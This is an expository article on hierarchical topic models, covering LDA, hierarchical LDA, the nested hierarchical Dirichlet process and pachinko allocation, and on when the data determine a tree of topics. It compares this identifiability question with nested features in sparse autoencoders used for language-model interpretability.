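# Hierarchical topic models, anchor words and the recovery of nested features in sparse dictionaries

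## Topics, sparse dictionaries and what it means to recover a tree

A topic model is a statistical model of a collection of documents in which every document mixes a handful of topics. A topic is a probability distribution over the words of a fixed vocabulary. A finance topic, for example, gives high probability to "shares" and "market" and almost none to "goalkeeper". The documents are unlabeled, so an algorithm uses only their word counts to infer topics that could have produced them. Hierarchical topic models, which statisticians have built since 2003, also arrange the topics in a tree, with general topics near the root and specific ones at the leaves.

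Twenty years later, a similar problem arose in the study of language models. To learn what happens inside a model, researchers record its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each piece of text. They then use a sparse autoencoder to break these lists into sums of learned directions. Some of the directions seem to stand for general properties and others for special cases of them. Both fields therefore have algorithms that return general parts with specific parts beneath them, and in both, a quite different arrangement might have fitted equally well.

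### Documents as points in a simplex

Put the collection in a matrix with one row per word and one column per document. Let each entry be the probability of that word in that document, meaning the share it would take if the document went on forever. Call this matrix $P$. The basic topic model, which Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, credit to Hofmann, is a factorization:

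$$P = A\Theta$$

Each column of $A$ is a topic. Each column of $\Theta$ holds one document's topic proportions $\theta$, nonnegative numbers that sum to one. A document's word probabilities are therefore a weighted average of the topics, $\theta_1 A_1 + \dots + \theta_K A_K$. Word frequencies in real documents scatter around $P$, and they scatter less in longer documents.

The best-known version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced. It adds an account of where the proportions come from. A document arises like this:

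1. Choose its length $N$. (The authors use a Poisson distribution, but nothing later depends on that.)
2. Draw its topic proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_k \theta_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$.
3. For each of the $N$ words, draw a topic with probabilities $\theta$, then draw the word from that topic.

The numbers $\alpha_k$ are hyperparameters that set the prior distribution. The analyst picks them, estimates them or gives them their own prior. If they all equal 1, every $\theta$ is equally likely. Values below 1 favour documents in which a few topics dominate. Fitting LDA means inferring the topics from the words. On 16,000 Associated Press articles, with the number of topics set to 100, the authors got one topic whose most probable words included "film", "music" and "theater". They named it "Arts" themselves, because the algorithm returned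 only the probabilities.

The same model can be described geometrically. With a three-word vocabulary, every word distribution is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents a text that repeats a single word. With more words, the triangle becomes its higher-dimensional equivalent, a simplex. The topics are a few points inside it that form the corners of a smaller simplex, the topic simplex. Each document is a weighted average of topics, so it lies in the topic simplex. An older clustering model, the mixture of unigrams, puts every document exactly at a corner, which makes the corners easy to see. LDA allows documents anywhere in the topic simplex, so there may be none near a corner. *Learning Topic Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) describes recovering the topics as finding a figure with $K$ corners that encloses all the documents.

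### One collection, two sets of topics

There may be many such figures. Take a vocabulary of three words, "pitch", "puck" and "team", and three documents with word probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Two topics suffice to produce them, but here are two different pairs that both do so exactly:

| | Blended pair | Pure pair |
|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0, 0.2) |
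| Topic 2 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| Proportions in document 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| Proportions in document 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Proportions in document 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.375, 0.625) |

For "pitch" in document 1, the blended pair gives 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the pure pair gives 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The other entries also agree. But the two pairs describe the collection differently, since "puck" makes up a fifth of the words in topic 1 under the blended pair and never occurs there under the pure pair.

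The algebra behind this is short. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$A\Theta = (AQ)(Q^{-1}\Theta),$$

so without constraints every factorization has endless rivals. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, explain that the ban on negative entries removes many choices of $Q$ but in general leaves some. In the example, multiplying the pure topics by a $Q$ with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) produces the blended ones. In the picture, all three documents lie on one line across the triangle, bunched in the middle, and any stretch of that line that covers them has ends that can serve as topics.

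Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that enough data would reveal it. Topics need only be identifiable up to relabelling, since their numbering is arbitrary. The topics in the example are not identifiable, and a million more documents from the same middle stretch would not help. A single document at (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) would rule out the blended pair, because no mixture of those two topics can produce it.

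Without such a document, the analyst has to add a condition. One option is to require each topic to have an anchor word, a word that no other topic uses. Only the pure pair meets this condition. Another option is to prefer the smallest figure that encloses the documents, as Chen and colleagues do. Here that rule rejects both pairs and picks documents 1 and 3 as the topics. These two sensible conditions select opposite ends of the range, and the data can't determine which is right. LDA's Dirichlet prior also adds a condition. Chen and colleagues note that if the proportions come from a known distribution that covers the whole topic simplex, the topics are identifiable as long as they are linearly independent. This uniqueness depends on an assumption about $\theta$, which nobody observes.

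On 1,683 news articles with five topics, Fu and colleagues found that LDA spread the vocabulary of the 1998 White House scandal over several topics, while a method with an identifiability guarantee returned five clean news stories. They present this as a practical consequence of lacking such a guarantee. One collection is weak evidence, though, and LDA's fitting algorithms are approximate, so the spread could come from the fitting as easily as from the model.

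### Topics, links and levels

A topic tree includes the topics, the parent-child links between them, and each topic's level, meaning its distance from the root. A method can recover some of these and miss the others.

Chakraborty, Lei and Nguyen (2024), in *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models*, define a model with an abstract tree and a separate map that assigns a topic to each node. Every document follows one path from the root to a leaf and mixes only the topics on that path. They then arrange seven fixed topics on a tree in two opposite orders. Topic 1 is at the root in one arrangement, so all documents can use it, and topic 7 is at the root in the other. The seven word distributions are the same in both arrangements, but the documents differ because different topics occur together. A complete and correct list of topics therefore does not determine how the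 topics are linked in the tree. If the data contain any information about the links, it is in which topics share documents.

Even then, the topics' levels can remain undetermined. Flat LDA is a special case of the same model in which the tree has a single path and every document uses all $K$ topics. If the Dirichlet prior is symmetric, reordering the topics along that path doesn't change the distribution of documents, so no topic is meaningfully higher than another.

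A topic higher in the tree is not automatically more general. In *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies*, which sets out hierarchical LDA, Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007) say that they do not formally define a topic's level of abstraction. They rely on a statistical procedure to put widely used words near the root.

### Two kinds of parent

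Suppose a tree has "sports" above "soccer" and "hockey". Researchers have given two answers to what the sports topic should contain, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

In hierarchical LDA, a parent topic holds the words that all documents beneath it have in common, and its children hold the rest. Blei, Griffiths and Jordan stress that "the internal nodes are not summaries of their children". For example, a soccer article takes some of its words from the parent topic, sports, and others from the child topic, soccer.

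Wang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies*, use a mixture parent instead. All words come from the leaves, and a parent's word distribution is the weighted average of its children's:

$$\phi_{\text{parent}} = \sum_z \frac{\alpha_z}{\alpha_0}\,\phi_z$$

Here $\phi_z$ is the word distribution of child $z$, $\alpha_z$ is that child's Dirichlet parameter and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these parameters over the children. With four words and equal weights, the two kinds of tree could look like this:

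| | team | season | pitch | puck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-vocabulary parent: sports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| its child soccer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| its child hockey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture parent: sports | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| its child soccer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| its child hockey | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

An article that draws half its words from the shared-vocabulary parent and half from that parent's soccer child has word probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0). An article that draws all its words from the mixture parent's soccer child has the same probabilities. If every article split its words evenly between parent and child in the shared-vocabulary tree, the collection would fit both trees equally well. The trees can be distinguished only if the share of general words varies across soccer articles, which the mixture tree in the table does not allow.

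### Sparse autoencoders and nested features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the activations of a one-layer language model. In their scheme an activation vector $x$ becomes

$$x \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_k$ is a direction of length one, and the weights $a_k$ are nonnegative and almost all zero. An encoder computes the weights from $x$ with a linear map and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_k a_k$, and this penalty keeps most weights at zero. The layer had 512 neurons, while the dictionaries ran from 512 directions to 131,072. The reason for such large dictionaries is the hypothesis of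 superposition: a network can pack more features than it has neurons into one layer, provided that few are active at a time.

A feature here is a property that the language model represents. Our working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. A latent is one element of the SAE's learned dictionary, and may or may not match a feature.

Features are nested when one is active only if the other is. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls the first feature the child and the second the parent. In its spelling example, the child is the token "short" and the parent is "starts with S", since "short" always starts with S but many other tokens do too. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses a semantic family, with fruit as the parent of apple, banana and pear.

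The likeness to topic models is close. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, set LDA beside a topic model for continuous vectors and point out that in both the expected observation is linear in the topic proportions. The constraints differ:

| | Topic model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Object to decompose | word probabilities of a document | activation vector |
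| Building blocks | topics, nonnegative and summing to one | directions of length one, entries of either sign |
| Weights | nonnegative, summing to one | nonnegative, few above zero |
| Number of blocks | usually far below the number of words | usually above the number of dimensions |
| Nesting | a soccer article can also draw on the sports topic | a child feature fires only with its parent |

The last row applies to the shared-vocabulary parent but not to a mixture parent, which has no weight of its own in a document and so cannot "fire".

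If there are only a few topics and they are linearly independent, knowing $A$ determines each document's $\theta$, but when a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, the weights may not be unique even if the dictionary is known. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well with different latents active. Classical theory avoids this problem by requiring that directions overlap little, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) judges that strong overlap is likely unavoidable in language models.

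*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two features always appear together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Nested features only partly fit this case, because the child never appears without the parent, but the parent sometimes appears alone, which makes its direction visible. An SAE can represent an input that contains both features with two latents, or with one latent whose direction is the sum of the parent and child directions. Chanin and colleagues call the second outcome feature absorption.

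Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if, with unlimited data, two training runs must yield nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same weights, up to order and sign. This is a weaker requirement than recovering the language model's true features, since two runs could agree on the same wrong answer. Their guarantee also assumes that, for every latent, two random inputs sometimes share that latent and no other. A child that fires only with its parent breaks this assumption, because any two inputs that share the child also share the parent. The guarantee therefore does not cover nested features, though they may still be recoverable.

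### In the data or in the model

The founders of both methods were cautious about saying what topics and features are. In a footnote to the LDA paper, Blei and colleagues made "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their usefulness in representing distributions over words. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model.

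The question is harder to ignore for trees, because people build the hierarchy into the method, which will then return one whether or not the data contain it. Hierarchical LDA has a prior over trees. Some recent SAEs have dictionaries at nested scales or gates that tie a child latent to its parent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) lists both designs among the ways to impose organization on features.

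The data determine the tree if all trees that fit the distribution equally well are the same apart from their labels. If several distinct trees fit equally well, the tree depends on the model, because a prior, a sparsity penalty or the analyst's choice of parent selects among them. Topics, links and levels may differ in this respect, even within the same tree.

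## The nested Chinese restaurant process and hierarchical LDA, 2003 to 2012

Fitting a topic tree requires choosing its shape, meaning how many branches leave the root and each node below it. Hofmann had arranged topics in a tree in 1999 but left open how to choose the shape. Comparing every possible tree is infeasible, because even a few dozen topics can form an astronomical number of them. In *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (2003), Blei, Griffiths and colleagues treated the tree as one of the unknowns. They put a prior distribution on trees, so that the documents could raise the probability of some trees and lower that of others. They built the topic model hierarchical LDA on this prior. In a longer paper, Blei and colleagues later extended it to trees of unlimited depth.

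### A prior on trees

The prior starts from a rule for sorting items into groups, the Chinese restaurant process. Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins coined the name in the early 1980s, after San Francisco restaurants that seemed never to run out of seats. Customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables, and the first sits at the first table. Customer $n$ then joins an occupied table $i$, where $n_i$ people already sit, or starts a new one:

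$$p(\text{table } i) = \frac{n_i}{\gamma + n - 1}, \qquad p(\text{new table}) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + n - 1}$$

Tables with more customers therefore gain new ones faster, and a larger $\gamma$ makes new tables more common. The number of tables has no upper limit but grows slowly. With $\gamma = 1$, a thousand customers occupy about 7 tables on average and a million occupy about 14.

The order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of a seating plan. With $\gamma = 1$, the chance that the first two customers share a table and the third sits alone is 1/2 × 1/3, and so is the chance that the first sits alone and the other two share. Statisticians call this property exchangeability, and the fitting algorithm depends on it.

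In the nested Chinese restaurant process, every table has a card naming another restaurant, and each restaurant is named on exactly one card, so the restaurants form a tree. A tourist eats at the root restaurant on the first evening. On the second evening he goes to the restaurant named on his table's card and picks a table there by the same rule, counting only the people who came to that restaurant before him. His route is a path down the tree. In a topic model, the tourists are documents, and each restaurant is a node with a topic.

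Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and that ten documents have already taken paths through a three-level tree. At the root they split 6 and 4. The six then split 5 and 1, and the four stay together. The eleventh document has these options:

| Path of the eleventh document | Probability |
|---|---|
| Larger branch, then the child with five documents | 6/11 × 5/7 ≈ 0.39 |
| Larger branch, then the child with one document | 6/11 × 1/7 ≈ 0.08 |
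| Larger branch, then a new child | 6/11 × 1/7 ≈ 0.08 |
| Smaller branch, then the child with four documents | 4/11 × 4/5 ≈ 0.29 |
| Smaller branch, then a new child | 4/11 × 1/5 ≈ 0.07 |
| New branch at the root | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

These probabilities, which do not yet take the document's words into account, favour trees with a few heavily used paths and some rarely used ones, whatever the collection is about.

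### How hierarchical LDA generates a document

In the longer paper the model has these steps:

1. For every node of the infinite tree, draw a topic from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal $\eta$.
2. For each document, draw one path from the nested Chinese restaurant process.
3. Draw the document's topic proportions $\theta$ over the levels of that path.
4. For each word, draw a level with probabilities $\theta$, then draw the word from the topic at that level.

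Step 3 uses a procedure called stick-breaking. Take a stick of length one, break off a fraction $V_1$ for the root, break a fraction $V_2$ off the remainder for the second level, and continue in the same way:

$$\theta_\ell = V_\ell \prod_{j<\ell} (1 - V_j)$$

Each $V$ is a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a beta distribution. The hyperparameter $m$ is the distribution's mean, and a second hyperparameter, $\pi$, sets how closely the fractions cluster around it. If $m = 0.5$, the levels receive on average a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The 2003 version fixed the depth of the tree and drew $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution instead.

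The infinite tree causes no practical trouble, since a finite collection of documents reaches only finitely many nodes. It also lets a new document start a new branch at any node if its words fit none of the existing topics well.

### Why general words move toward the root

The root topic becomes general without being labeled as such, because every path passes through it and stick-breaking usually gives it a large share of each document's words. With $m = 0.5$, that share is about half. The collection can have a high probability only if the root topic concentrates on words that occur in all the documents. Each topic one level down generates words only for the documents on its branch, so it can specialize in their vocabulary, and the leaves can specialize further.

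This pressure comes partly from the documents and partly from the assumption that higher levels tend to receive more words. Where the tree branches, the parent topic is available to more documents than either child, and the pattern of shared words can show which topic is which. If a node has a single child, both topics are available to exactly the same documents, so their order depends on the assumption.

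The same mechanism explains why the parents in hierarchical LDA do not summarize their children. In ordinary hierarchical clustering, each document is a leaf and an algorithm merges similar groups, so a parent averages everything below it and shares many frequent words with its children. In hierarchical LDA, once the sports topic supplies "season", the soccer topic gains little by supplying it again and can give the probability to "pitch". In the tree that Blei and colleagues learned from computer science abstracts, a node's most probable words differ from those of its children. However, these are shared-vocabulary parents mostly because of a tendency of the fit, since the model allows a word to have high probability in both parent and child.

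### Fitting the tree

Given the documents, Bayes' rule defines a posterior distribution over trees, paths and levels, but no one can compute it exactly. Gibbs sampling approximates it by repeatedly redrawing one unknown at a time from its distribution given the current values of all the others. After enough steps, the samples follow the posterior. Integrating out the topics and the proportions $\theta$ leaves a path for each document and a level for each word, and the sampler alternates between redrawing paths and levels.

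The first step takes a document out of the tree and draws a new path for it:

$$p(\text{path} \mid \text{rest}) \propto p(\text{path} \mid \text{other paths}, \gamma)\; p(\text{its words} \mid \text{path, levels, other documents}, \eta)$$

The first factor is the restaurant rule. Because the documents are exchangeable, the algorithm can treat any document as the last to arrive, so in the example above it would score the six paths in the table. The second factor measures how well the document's words match the words from other documents assigned to the nodes on that path. The algorithm has to draw the whole path at once because the options at each level depend on the node above.

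The second step keeps the path and redraws the level of each word:

$$p(\text{level } \ell \mid \text{rest}) \propto p(\ell \mid \text{levels of the document's other words}, m, \pi) \times \frac{\text{count of this word at the node} + \eta}{\text{count of all words at the node} + V\eta}$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose "goalkeeper" accounts for 30 of 1,000 words at the soccer node and 30 of 20,000 at the root. If we ignore the small $\eta$, the last factor favours the soccer node by 20 to 1. If the first factor favours the root by 2 to 1, the odds are still 10 to 1 that the word is assigned to the soccer node.

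Blei and colleagues show one such state for the abstract of a well-known paper on the maximum-flow problem. "Algorithm" and "time" are at the middle level, and "vertex", "network" and "graphs" are at the bottom, along with "original", which is not a specialized term.

The sampler can get stuck, so the 2003 experiments restarted it 25 times from random positions and kept the run with the highest average posterior likelihood. Wang and Blei used 200 restarts in *Variational Inference for the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*. In *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) trace much of the difficulty to the alternation between sampling paths and sampling levels. For example, if a soccer article has been assigned to the hockey path, the hockey topic gives "pitch" a low probability, so the level step moves that word up to the root.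 When the path step next evaluates the soccer path, "pitch" is still at the root, where it counts equally for both paths, so it doesn't raise the soccer path's score. The log probabilities of different paths can also differ by hundreds, so the sampler's randomness almost never moves the article off the wrong path.

Their remedy is to ignore the current levels when choosing paths during the first rounds. With this and a faster implementation, they extracted 1,722 topics from 131 million web documents in seven hours on 50 machines. They also report that different runs produce different numbers of topics even with identical hyperparameters. Blei and colleagues print trees from the single most probable state that the sampler found, which doesn't show how many other states were nearly as probable.

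### Tests on known trees

Testing whether the method recovers the right tree requires documents whose tree is known, so the researchers generated artificial documents from the model itself. In 2003 they began with a simpler problem, estimating the number of topics in a flat model. On 210 collections with between 5 and 25 topics, the Chinese restaurant process prior came closer to the true number than Bayes factors, a standard method that needs a separate run for every candidate number.

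They then drew 50 collections from each of five three-level trees. Each collection had 100 documents of 1,000 words, over a vocabulary of 100. Out of the 50 collections for each tree, the sampler's results were:

| Leaves below each branch of the true tree | Exact tree | One leaf wrong | Two leaves wrong | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 5 | 35 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 24 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
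| 6, 6, 6, 4 | 26 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 15 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 25 | 11 | 8 | 6 |

No inferred tree was off by more than three nodes. That is a good result for a search over so many trees, but about half of the inferred trees were not exactly right.

The longer paper's simulation looks better. Blei and colleagues drew ten data sets, each with 100 documents of 250 words and again a vocabulary of 100. They set $\eta = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 1$ and limited the tree to three levels. The sampler recovered eight of the ten trees exactly. In one of the other two data sets, it assigned a single document to the wrong path. In the other, the inferred tree had a higher posterior probability than the true one.

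More restarts or a better search algorithm could not have corrected this last error, because the search had found a tree that scored higher under the model than the true tree. The authors attribute the error to the finite amount of data. More documents should remove this kind of error if the tree is identifiable, but ten simulations cannot establish that it is.

The small $\eta$ also made the problem easy. When $\eta = 0.005$ and the vocabulary has 100 words, two words drawn from the same topic are identical with probability 0.67 on average, so a typical topic consists of little more than one word. In the 2003 simulation $\eta$ was 0.1, and the same probability was 0.10. The two simulations also used different trees and document lengths, so the sparser topics may not explain all of the improvement. Blei and colleagues warn that "in general we cannot expect to always find the exact tree".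 They expect more trouble when topics resemble each other or words have several meanings, as in nearly any real collection. Real documents also need not follow a single path, as the simulated ones did.

### Trees from scientific abstracts

The first real documents used to test hierarchical LDA, in 2003, were 1,717 abstracts from the machine learning conference NIPS. Below the root, the tree separated neuroscience from machine learning, and lower down it had topics for speech recognition, reinforcement learning and analog chips. One leaf's word list began with "b", "x", "e", "n" and "p", which look like fragments of formulas.

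The longer paper presents trees for three journals, each with three levels:

| Journal | Abstracts | Topics | Areas found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM*, 1987–2004 | 536 | 25 | databases, algorithms, programming languages, networking |
| *Psychological Review*, 1967–2003 | 1,272 | 52 | behavioral, social and cognitive psychology |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 1991–2001 | 12,913 | 56 | neuroscience, immunology, population genetics, enzymology |

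In the computer science tree, networking divides further into verification and queuing. In all three trees the root contains function words such as "the" and "of", so the subject matter starts at the second level.

A reader who knows these fields will recognize the groups, and the algorithm had no titles, keywords or author names to work from. The authors stress that the same procedure and hyperparameters gave very different trees for different journals, though they lowered $\gamma$ for the largest collection to keep its tree to a reasonable size. They also set $\eta$ to 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 from top to bottom, which encourages broad topics at the top and narrow ones at the leaves, and biased the level proportions toward the upper levels. Some of the progression from general to specific topics therefore came from these settings rather than from the abstracts. The division into databases and networking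 is better evidence of structure in the documents, because the settings did not build it in.

Wang and Blei fitted a topic tree to the same computer science abstracts using variational inference, which replaces sampling with a search for a simpler distribution close to the posterior. Their tree had 30 nodes, compared with 25 in the earlier one, and they describe the results as quite similar. They judged the similarity by eye and used a different prior for the topics.

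### Prediction compared with flat LDA

Blei and colleagues also compared how well hierarchical LDA and flat LDA predicted held-out documents, since recognizable topics might still describe the documents poorly. They used five-fold cross-validation on the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts, fitting both models to four fifths of the abstracts and calculating the probability of the remaining fifth. This time they left the tree's depth unlimited and placed priors on the hyperparameters, and the preferred tree had about 140 topics. They then ran flat LDA with various numbers of topics around 140, and hierarchical LDA predicted better than flat LDA at every number they tried.

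They expected LDA to predict better than hierarchical LDA on large collections, given enough topics and sensible hyperparameters, because LDA lets a document combine any topics while hierarchical LDA restricts it to one path. They recommended hierarchical LDA for prediction only when the number of topics must stay fairly small. On the 536 short abstracts, the restriction may have helped by preventing overfitting. If so, hierarchical LDA's better score does not show that computer science papers follow single paths.

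The comparison also relied on a weak estimator of held-out probability, the harmonic mean method, which averages the inverse of a document's probability over many sampled states and then inverts the result. States under which the document is very improbable dominate that average, but a sampler seldom visits them. Wallach, Murray and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models*, tested the method with flat LDA on two synthetic and three real data sets. It "wildly overestimated" the held-out probability on all five, and in effect each estimate rested on one sample or very few. They warn that such errors can change the outcome of a model comparison. They did not repeat the comparison with hierarchical LDA. Its lead might survive a better estimator, but there is little reason to trust the reported size of that lead.

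### One path per document

Restricting each document to one path also affects the tree. In *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, Paisley, Wang and colleagues (2012) give the example of a sports report about an injured player and a medical journal article about an athletic injury. Both need words from sports and medicine, but neither subject is part of the other. Hierarchical LDA can put a medical topic beneath sports for the first article and a sports topic beneath medicine for the second, or it can create a blended topic for both. Medical vocabulary then appears in several topics, each estimated from only some of the medical text. A medical node under sports would result from the one-path rule and would not be evidence of how the subjects are related.

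Adding more levels does not solve the problem. Analysts usually stop at three because the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, and three levels give each document only three topics, one of them the root. "Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process" (2003) had already recognized this limitation and suggested letting documents mix several paths.

The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process does this by giving each word its own path. All documents still share one tree, in which every node $i$ has a distribution $G_i$ over its children. Each document $d$ draws its own version of that distribution,

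$$G_i^{(d)} \sim \text{DP}(\beta\, G_i),$$

where DP stands for the Dirichlet process, which here keeps the same children but gives them new weights. The document also draws a stopping probability $U_{d,i}$ for every node. To generate a word, start at the root and move to a child according to the document's weights. At that node, stop with probability $U_{d,i}$ and draw the word from the node's topic, or else continue to one of its children and repeat. (The root serves only as a starting point here, unless the analyst gives it a topic.)

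For instance, 70% of the words in the report on the injured player might go toward sports and 30% toward medicine. If the stopping probability is one half at both nodes, the general sports topic supplies 35% of the words and the general medicine topic 15%. The other half comes from more specific topics on the two branches.

The hyperparameter $\beta$ controls how widely a document's words can spread across the tree. When $\beta$ is small, nearly all the weight at each node falls on one child, so most words follow the same path. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all words follow the same path, and the model reduces to the nested Chinese restaurant process, which hierarchical LDA uses to assign each document a single path.

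Paisley and colleagues first tested the model on the three journals, with 5,000 abstracts from the largest. They compared it with Wang and Blei's results for the one-path model. The figures are average log probabilities per held-out word, so values closer to zero are better:

| Model and fitting method | *Journal of the ACM* | *Psychological Review* | *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* |
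|---|---|---|---|
| Many paths, variational | −5.405 | −5.674 | −6.304 |
| One path, variational | −5.433 | −5.843 | −6.574 |
| One path, Gibbs sampling | −5.392 | −5.783 | −6.496 |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison, since both models use variational inference. The many-path model scores better than the one-path model on all three journals, and its gain in probability per word grows with the size of the collection, from about 3% on the smallest to about 31% on the largest. On the smallest, Gibbs sampling with one path still has the best score of all, so the fitting algorithm made more difference there than the model.

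The next test used 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million Wikipedia pages. The model predicted held-out words better than LDA and better than the hierarchical Dirichlet process, a flat model that infers the number of topics. One pass through the newspaper articles took about 20 hours on a desktop computer. A typical article used about 12 topics, four times as many as a three-level path contains. In the resulting tree, sports divided into individual sports and then apparently into teams, and foreign affairs mostly by region.

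This hierarchy came partly from the initialization. Before fitting the model, the authors sorted a sample of around 10,000 documents into 20 clusters, then twice subtracted each cluster's average word distribution from its members and clustered what remained. The fit therefore started from a tree that already ran from general to specific. The authors tested the model only on real collections, where the true tree is unknown, so their results concern prediction and plausibility, not whether the model can recover it.

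Allowing many paths also weakens the evidence for the links. Under hierarchical LDA, a document that uses the soccer topic cannot use the hockey topic beside it, so the data provide clear evidence about which topics belong on the same path. In the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process, any two topics can appear in the same document. The only evidence in the documents for one tree over another is how often topics occur together, and the strength of that evidence depends on $\beta$.

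## Pachinko allocation and graphs of topic correlations, 2006 to 2008

If the main evidence for an arrangement of topics is how often they occur together, a model can represent those patterns directly, without a tree. Li and McCallum (2006) did this in *Pachinko Allocation*, six years before the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process. They started from a weakness of LDA, whose single Dirichlet distribution makes topics occur almost independently. LDA therefore cannot represent that insurance often shares a document with health and seldom with cooking. They also argued that LDA is slow to form very specific topics, because it allows every combination of topics, and many combinations of specific topics would be nonsense.

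David Blei and John Lafferty had just proposed another remedy, the correlated topic model, whose covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of topics. The model captures only pairwise correlations, and the number of entries grows with the square of the number of topics.

### Topics made of topics

Pachinko allocation arranges words and topics in a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. A node can have several parents, which a tree does not allow. The leaves are the words of the vocabulary. Every other node has a Dirichlet distribution over its children, which can be words or other topics.

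To generate a document, pachinko allocation draws a set of child probabilities from each node's Dirichlet distribution. Then, for each word, it starts at the root and moves from parent to child according to these probabilities until it reaches a leaf. The name comes from pachinko, a Japanese game in which metal balls bounce down through pins into bins. LDA is the special case with one layer of topics between the root and the words.

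Li and McCallum's example is a collection about cooking, health, insurance and drugs. Cooking often occurs with health, while health, insurance and drugs often occur together. One upper node therefore has cooking and health as its children, and another has health, insurance and drugs, so health has two parents.

All their experiments use a graph with four levels: the root, a layer of super-topics, a layer of sub-topics, and the words. A sub-topic is an ordinary topic, with one word distribution for the whole collection. A super-topic $k$ has no words of its own, only a Dirichlet weight $\alpha_{kj}$ for each sub-topic $j$. Every super-topic has a link to every sub-topic, so the "graph" is really a matrix of weights. In the example, it might look like this:

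| | cooking | health | insurance | drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-topic 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Super-topic 2 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A document that uses only super-topic 1 takes, on average, about half its words from cooking and half from health. The paper's largest such model for the NIPS abstracts had 50 super-topics and 180 sub-topics, with 9,000 weights, one for each pair. Its diagram of a few super-topics looks much sparser because it shows only links chosen from each super-topic's ten strongest.

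The analyst fixes most of the structure in advance:

| Part of the model | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|
| Numbers of super-topics and sub-topics | fixed |
| Which nodes have links | fixed, all pairs in adjacent layers |
| Root's Dirichlet parameters | fixed at 0.01 |
| Prior on the sub-topics' word distributions | fixed at 0.01 |
| Weights $\alpha_{kj}$ | learned |
| Word distributions of the sub-topics | learned |

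In the factorization $P = A\Theta$, the sub-topics are the columns of $A$, and the super-topics affect only the prior distribution of the proportions in $\Theta$. Each super-topic still implies an average word distribution, with the sub-topics weighted by $\alpha_{kj}$, so it is a mixture parent whose children can also belong to other parents.

### Fitting the weights

The Gibbs sampler redraws a super-topic and a sub-topic together for each word $w$ in document $d$:

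$$p(k, j \mid \text{rest}) \propto \frac{n^{(d)}_{k} + \alpha_{rk}}{n^{(d)} + \sum_{k'} \alpha_{rk'}} \times \frac{n^{(d)}_{kj} + \alpha_{kj}}{n^{(d)}_{k} + \sum_{j'} \alpha_{kj'}} \times \frac{n_{jw} + \beta}{n_j + V\beta}$$

Here $n^{(d)}$ is the number of other words in the document, $n^{(d)}_k$ is the number of those assigned to super-topic $k$, and $n^{(d)}_{kj}$ is the number assigned to sub-topic $j$ through $k$. Across the whole collection, $n_{jw}$ is the number of times sub-topic $j$ has produced the word $w$, and $n_j$ is the number of times it has produced any word. The $\alpha_{rk}$ are the root's parameters, $\beta$ is the prior on words, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

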